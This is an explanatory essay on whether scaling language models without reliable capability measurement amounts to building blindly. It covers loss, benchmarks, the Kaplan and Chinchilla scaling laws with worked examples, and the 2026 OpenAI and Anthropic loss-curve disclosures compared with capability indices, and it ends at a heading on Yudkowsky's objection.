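# Is scaling language models without reliable capability measurement building blindly?

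## The claim that scaling is blind

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means building bigger models and training them on more text with more computation. They can forecast quite accurately how much this will reduce a model's prediction errors. They are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do, and they have trouble measuring this even after training. Some critics conclude that companies are building powerful systems blindly, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could arrive without anyone noticing.

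### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number that training can adjust. These numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is its size. GPT-3, which OpenAI made in 2020, had 175 billion. Everything the model can do comes from the values its parameters take during training, not from rules of grammar or arithmetic that someone wrote into it.

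The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with random parameters. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) illustrates this with the phrase "the cat jumped on the", whose five words already narrow down the sixth. An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Because the next token is already in the text, no person has to label anything, and the process can be repeated over trillions of examples.

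Training frontier models, the most capable of the day, is a large industrial project. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months, use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and cost about $500 million in computing. Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the same report.

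Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger pretraining runs, while recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

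### Loss and benchmarks

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions. For a single token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all tokens before it)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. The loss is 2.30 at a probability of one tenth and zero at a probability of one, so lower is better. Researchers usually average the loss over text kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising. They also report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

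Pretraining loss describes only the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model can draft a contract or find a flaw in a program.

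Developers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from chemistry to law, and random guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 led with 43.9% when researchers published MMLU in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93% because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. With scores close to that ceiling, AI companies stopped reporting them.

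A model's capability is what it can do when its users prompt, equip and train it to do its best, whether or not a test has shown it. A benchmark score also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the difference with mazes. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes may be poor at mazes if the set was trivial, or excellent if it was very hard. A statement about capability would give something like the largest maze the system reliably solves, and it should stay the same when the tester switches to a harder set. Testers can't observe capability directly, so they have to infer it from performance, which requires knowing how difficult each task is and which abilities it needs. Burden adds that the purpose of testing is prediction, because anyone who declares a system fit for use is forecasting how it will behave on new tasks.

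### The argument

The argument that scaling is blind has several versions, most of which can be stated as five premises. Each of the last two is also a conclusion drawn from the premises before it.

1. Developers choose the scale of a model in advance.
2. Scale fixes the model's loss, but not its abilities.
3. Tests made after training lag behind the models.
4. So developers do not know what they are building.
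5. So AGI could arrive undetected.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is an early statement of the first two premises from inside the industry. Ganguli and Hernandez wrote it as employees of Anthropic, and their co-authors included Kaplan and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes the paradox that a simple formula, called a scaling law, can predict how loss falls as model size, data and compute increase, while the specific abilities of the resulting model come as a surprise.

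Predictable loss encourages companies to invest in large models. A company can work out beforehand what a given reduction in loss will cost, and it can expect a return because lower loss tends on average to accompany better performance on many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues said that scaling laws "de-risk" large models in this way, in contrast to research projects with open-ended costs and uncertain results. But the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when the company releases the model, including what harm it might cause.

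The paper's best-known example is three-digit addition, which OpenAI tested on GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had tested only the small models would have seen almost no success across several orders of magnitude in size, and would have had no reason to expect 80%. The paper also reports that versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, stayed below 30% on MMLU up to 6 billion parameters, while the full model of 280 billion reached 60%. Similarly, in a family of Google models that write programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

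These figures are out of date. AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and addition stopped being a useful test long before that. But the explanation that Ganguli and colleagues offered does not depend on the particular models. Loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on the task can jump while the average hardly moves. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season. Researchers call an ability that appears only in larger models emergent, and they dispute how many such jumps are real.

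The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide premise 2 more sharply, into a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls with compute along a predictable curve, and a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because loss either follows the curve or does not. They argue that the strong one cannot fail a test in its present form, because its proponents do not specify which abilities will appear or when. Proponents reply that larger models reliably reduce error on unseen data, and that breakthroughs in vision, audio and language have followed.

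Post-training, which the 2022 paper did not consider at length, also supports premise 2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Premise 3 concerns the tests. MMLU shows the simplest form of lag, in which models improve until an exam no longer separates them and somebody has to write a new one. In a 2026 essay, Lun Wang describes a less obvious form, arguing that testing rests on the assumption that the next model will be a stronger version of the last. If it is, test designers can keep up by writing harder questions of a familiar type. But if the next model differs in kind, those questions may miss the difference altogether, and scores could climb at their usual pace without recording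 the change that mattered.

*Why Evals are Hard*, a commentary by Mark Pesce in The Watershed, makes the closest published argument for the step to AGI. Pesce contends that early benchmarks were tractable because they covered narrow skills such as translation, where an answer was right or wrong. As models approach general intelligence, testers have to measure something that, he says, people have tried and failed to measure for 150 years. If so, no agreed test would show that AGI had arrived. Premise 5 also assumes, though its supporters often don't say so, that AGI would not become apparent in some other way, such as through the work it did once people began to use it.

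### Three meanings of "blind"

People who call scaling blind can mean that developers do not know before training what a model will do, that they do not know even after training, or that the public does not know what the developer knows. Any one of these could be true of a company without the others.

The addition example concerns blindness before training, a failure of forecasting that the developer can in principle fix by testing the finished model. Bengio and colleagues still listed such forecasting as an open problem in early 2026. They reported that researchers could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would emerge and disagreed about how unpredictable the jumps really were.

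Blindness after training is a different problem, because anyone with access can then test the model, but there are too many things to try. A general-purpose model accepts any request, and users can combine requests at will; Burden's example is solving an equation through a poem in Latin. The number of test items needed to cover the tasks evenly grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a model's makers may be unaware of most of its abilities until someone happens to supply the input that elicits them.

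Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment to show how a general model can develop a harmful ability, and a bias along with it, without anyone looking for either. Using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, they gave language models short descriptions and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. Nobody had built the models for this task. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring algorithm. When the description included race, that model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers opposed any use of language models for this purpose.

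The public's blindness comes from limited disclosure. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how a model performed on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. Companies also run internal models more capable than those they sell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes figures that companies could publish. Companies have begun to release some figures. OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss curves in late 2026, which Kaplan describes as data that labs rarely share.

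Outside inspection only partly closes this gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, obtained extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so readers of the assessment know less than Anthropic does. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

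### What would count for or against each premise

The premises can fail separately, and so different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| Evidence | Premise | Whose blindness, and when |
|---|---|---|
| How closely formulas predict loss from size, data and compute | 1, and the part of 2 about loss | Developers, before training |
| Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities | 2 | Developers, before training |
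| Success or failure in forecasting scores on particular tasks | 2 and 4 | Developers, before training |
| Benchmarks that models have outgrown, or that contain errors | 3 | Developers and public, after training |
| Abilities that a first test missed and later work brought out | 3 and 4 | Developers and public, after training |
| Trends on scales that combine many benchmarks | 2, 3 and 4 | Developers and public, before and after training |
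| Definitions of AGI, and signs of it outside formal tests | 5 | Developers and public, after training |
| What companies disclose and outside assessors may publish | 5 | Public only |

Disclosure matters to premise 5 because "undetected" could mean either that AGI's makers fail to recognise it or that they recognise it and tell nobody. Only the first would follow from premise 4.

Scaling optimists reply that overall capability has risen steadily enough to forecast, even where performance on single tasks has surprised people. They point to measures such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time.

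## How scaling laws predict loss from size, data and compute

Researchers fit a scaling law to the results of small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one. Developers need such predictions because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. If they choose the wrong model size or train on too little text, they find out only after spending the money.

### From small runs to a large one

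Researchers first train a family of small models that share a design but differ in size and in how much text they read. They record each model's final loss and fit a curve to the results. They extend the curve to the amount of compute they have available and use it to choose how large the model should be and how long to train it. They then train that model and compare its loss with the prediction.

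In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, and that some of the trends hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. Under such a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always lowers loss by the same percentage. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys the later literature, reports roughly the same exponent in nearly every study that fits a simple power law.

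Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but their answer was wrong. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the period were close to this recommendation. GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

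Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the parameters and which developers lower gradually over a run. The 2020 study had used one schedule for every run, so a result taken partway through, before the rate had come down, looked worse than a short run that had finished lowering the rate would have. Most of its models were also very small, and the curve bends slightly as models grow.

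To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10^21 operations. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum, and then rose. They extrapolated from the best sizes to Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times larger than the largest of the nine, and estimated that Gopher should have been about a quarter of its size and trained on over four times as much text. They then trained such a model, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60%.

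### The formula and a worked example

One of the three methods produced a formula that researchers still use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words could follow almost any phrase. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants are fitted to training runs, so a different body of text, or a different way of splitting it into tokens, would change them.

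Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by 18%, but adding more of either doesn't reduce E.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 divided by that gives a size term of 0.083. The model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, which gives a data term of 0.163. Adding both terms to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

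Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Splitting the increase evenly between N and D multiplies each by the square root of ten, or 3.16. The new model has 221 billion parameters and is trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.86.

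| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu's team at Epoch AI doubted the published constants because they implied that the best model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the study's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. The team recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658,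 which agree with the figure of 20.

The difference arose because the published exponents were rounded too heavily and the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. Stopping early also made the original margins of error far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The correction changes Chinchilla's predicted loss by less than 0.04, but it has a larger effect on extrapolations. With the published constants, unlimited size and data could lower Chinchilla's loss by another 0.25, and with the corrected ones by only 0.16. Two curves can therefore fit the models people have trained almost equally well and still give different estimates of how much improvement is left.

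### What the difference in loss reveals about abilities

When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. A reader could infer that the larger model is somewhat better at predicting text, and probably better at many things that depend on it, but not which things or by how much.

Loss need not improve equally on all kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher and found that Chinchilla's error per byte was 16% lower on old books from Project Gutenberg, 11% lower on computer code, and less than 3% lower on mathematics problems. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss but make their errors on quite different tokens.

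A numerical example illustrates the point Ganguli and colleagues made about single tasks. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and the probability a model gives the right digit rises from 0.1 to 1. Its arithmetic goes from poor to perfect, and its loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to zero. But its average loss falls by only 0.000023, about 0.03% of the gap between 1.94 and 1.86.

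The formula does not predict benchmark scores, but past results allow a rough guess at how much a lower loss would raise them. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss 0.06 lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. Someone might therefore expect a further fall of about 0.07 to bring another sizeable gain. That guess is fragile, because the corrected constants cut the predicted loss gap between the two models by more than half.

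### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

The best-known success of the method is now several years old. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company explained that it could not tune so large a model by trial and error, and had therefore built training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, the largest with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve of the form

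L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and c plays the part of E, the loss that no amount of compute removes. Here a and b are new constants, and b is negative. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and used none of that run's early results. The final loss landed very close to the curve.

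OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute, a much harder test than the factor of about 200 between Chinchilla and the small runs used to design it. The result is strong evidence that a developer can know a model's loss before training it. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation, though, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but warned that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

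### Where the laws break

OpenAI's prediction worked for models "trained using the same methodology". A scaling law applies to a particular model design, body of text and training procedure, and developers often change these.

Even with a fixed recipe, the small runs need more care than they often get. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. With four combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but predicted larger models poorly. The law became accurate only with 256. This may explain why other teams had judged small experiments unreliable. The researchers also found that small errors compound when someone extends the curve to larger models, so even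 a real law can forecast badly.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and data was similar for web pages and computer code, which suggests that the general shape of the scaling law holds across different kinds of text. But loss values from one kind of text don't apply to another. A model trained on textbooks will have a low loss on other textbooks, whatever its ability, so loss on any fixed sample partly reflects how closely the training text resembled that sample.

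Formulas that convert loss into accuracy on a task can be inaccurate for new architectures. Hu and colleagues fitted such formulas to one set of models and applied them to others that differed in training text, size and, in one case, basic design. The errors were about four times larger than on repeat runs of the original models, even though they used the true loss.

The formula also treats every training token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their claim to models trained on their data no more than once. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but Wikipedia was only about 1% of its text. By one of their estimates, a model with a trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens, 19 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. A developer who runs out of new text and repeats old text cannot simply enter the total token count for D.

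Developers may also have reasons not to follow the scaling law's ratio of tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many companies now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to serve to customers. The formula can still estimate the loss of such a model, but its parameter count no longer indicates how much compute was used to train it.

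Finally, scaling laws cover pretraining but not post-training, which supplies a growing share of the gains. They also do not forecast when a company will find a better training recipe. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025.

### The same loss for less compute

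Better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method needs 10^24 operations to reach a loss that used to take 4 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fourfold. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data also raised efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

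Much of the efficiency gain comes from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on simple tests because losses were not comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

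In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a much higher overall improvement, about sixfold a year. They used a scale that combines many benchmarks, so their estimate is for the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whereas the Chinchilla comparison was for the compute needed to reach a given loss. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and less than 3 × 10^24 after two.

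By contrast, Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, which is less than twofold a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, which may explain part of the gap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes many innovations as doing little or nothing in small runs and helping only in large ones. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that cuts the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. If so, no single rate of progress would hold at every scale, and sixfold a year is best read as a rough figure for capable models.

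Anthropic has given the clearest evidence of how much efficiency can improve frontier models. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. Outside estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

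Other companies' training runs may be much larger. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, reported in December 2026 that training compute for notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, but roughly half of the notable models had no estimate.

Compute is still important, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A company also needs it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money may go towards finding training recipes that make the final run cheaper.

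Developers choose a model's scale in advance, as the first premise of the argument that scaling is blind holds, but scale now determines less about the model than it used to. Two models with the same number of parameters, tokens and operations can differ greatly if one has a better training recipe, and a tester who waited for the next big increase in scale would miss the change. These efficiency gains weaken the argument's usual assumption that assessment falls behind because of growth in size and data, but the problem remains.

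The developer can partly make up for this by running small experiments with the new recipe and fitting a new law. That should let it forecast loss again, except where an innovation helps only in large runs. Outsiders are worse off, because training compute was one of the few things they could estimate, and their estimates for Claude had been wrong. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now a co-founder of Anthropic, expects capability gains to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little. In that case, holding size and data constant would not give testers time to catch up.

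## Whether training loss measures ability

If loss measured ability, developers could forecast both at once, and the argument that scaling is blind would lose its second premise. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that loss is key to understanding progress in AI and published the company's figures. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its loss curve and evidence that models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability.

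### Prediction, compression and intelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques behind modern AI's abilities use intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data.

Compression and prediction are the same task. A computer can store a text compactly by using short codes for tokens to which a model assigned high probability and long codes for tokens to which it assigned low probability. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The length of the compressed text is therefore the model's total loss on it, in different units.

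People usually link compression to intelligence because the easy patterns run out. A model first lowers its loss by learning spelling and common phrases. Many of the remaining errors occur where the next token depends on something harder, such as the result of a calculation or the value a piece of code will return. The model can reduce those errors only by getting better at working out the answer. So a model with a very low loss must have many abilities, but the argument doesn't imply that every fall in loss brings a useful ability.

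Lorica also notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well loss still matches the performance people perceive. This match is weak evidence, since people usually know which model is newer before they judge it.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

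Most of the fall since GPT-4 is recent. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, loss would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

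The factor of seven is much less certain than the direction. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend. The slower period was also uneven, and the first straight line averages a quick fall and a long plateau. At that line's rate of 0.022 a year, the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

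The same blog lists several doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the blog's author thinks this unlikely. Another concern is that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

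A new tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900 longer tokens that are harder to predict. A model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it predicted the whole file exactly as well as before. If OpenAI made no correction for this, the switch would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The years before 2026 would then look too flat, which would exaggerate their contrast with the steep fall in 2026. The switch would not produce that fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

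A change in the training text could have contributed to that fall. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another depended much more on the training text and the tokenizer than on the size of the model. If OpenAI added more code to its training text, the model's loss on code could have fallen faster than on other kinds of writing. Raschka expects companies to get some of their future gains from this sort of adjustment.

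The acceleration could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI applied a stock of unused ideas and computing power within a few months, loss would fall steeply until the stock ran out. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. It fits the date of the break well and is a good reason not to extend the steeper line far into the future.

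Anthropic's loss curve only partly supports a wider acceleration. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

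### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

In the reply, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) both report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
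| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

In addition to the wide gap between GPT-4o and o3, GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Ranking GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

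Loss is a better measure of ability when the models have had similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the intensive reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher than the other. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss sets a rough floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling. A low loss is therefore evidence that a model is at least fairly strong, but a high loss is poor evidence that it is weak.

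Even before post-training, models with equal loss can perform differently on a given task. Arkil Patel (2026) gives this warning to developers who use loss to choose between training recipes.

The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In late 2026, nostalgebraist added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both.

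The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or its own. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich have suggested a reason. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but not how well it uses a long series of output tokens to solve a problem. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of long outputs in some years and from better prediction in others, which would explain why the index rose steadily. Techkoll notes that this is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

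Another possibility is that the scales are uneven. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. It compares the capability index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points need not mean the same increase in intelligence at every level. Uneven scales could make a sevenfold acceleration in loss look small enough on the index to miss in noisy data.

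OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Someone who followed only the company's loss would have concluded that it had made little progress. OpenAI was not misled, because it also had benchmark results, but the example is a strong argument against relying on loss alone.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the link

Developers record pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect what a model learns in that stage. Measuring loss again afterward would not solve the problem, because the two stages reward different things. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what a person wrote. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt can succeed without resembling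 anything in the training text. As the model's output becomes less like human writing, the model may even become worse at predicting ordinary prose.

Much of what the model learns in this stage is how to work through long problems. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete all 50 correctly in about 36% of attempts. If it learns to notice and fix half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it will complete all 50 correctly in about 61% of attempts. Loss on human-written code barely reflects this kind of skill. Pachocki makes the related point that letting a model write out its reasoning does not reduce its perplexity.

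Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining because it can only reinforce successes that the model already sometimes produces. In a thousand attempts, a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will produce about ten successes to build on, while one that solves it once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. A lower loss therefore tends to raise what later training can achieve, but nobody can tell from the loss how much of that potential a company has used.

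### Yudkowsky's objection

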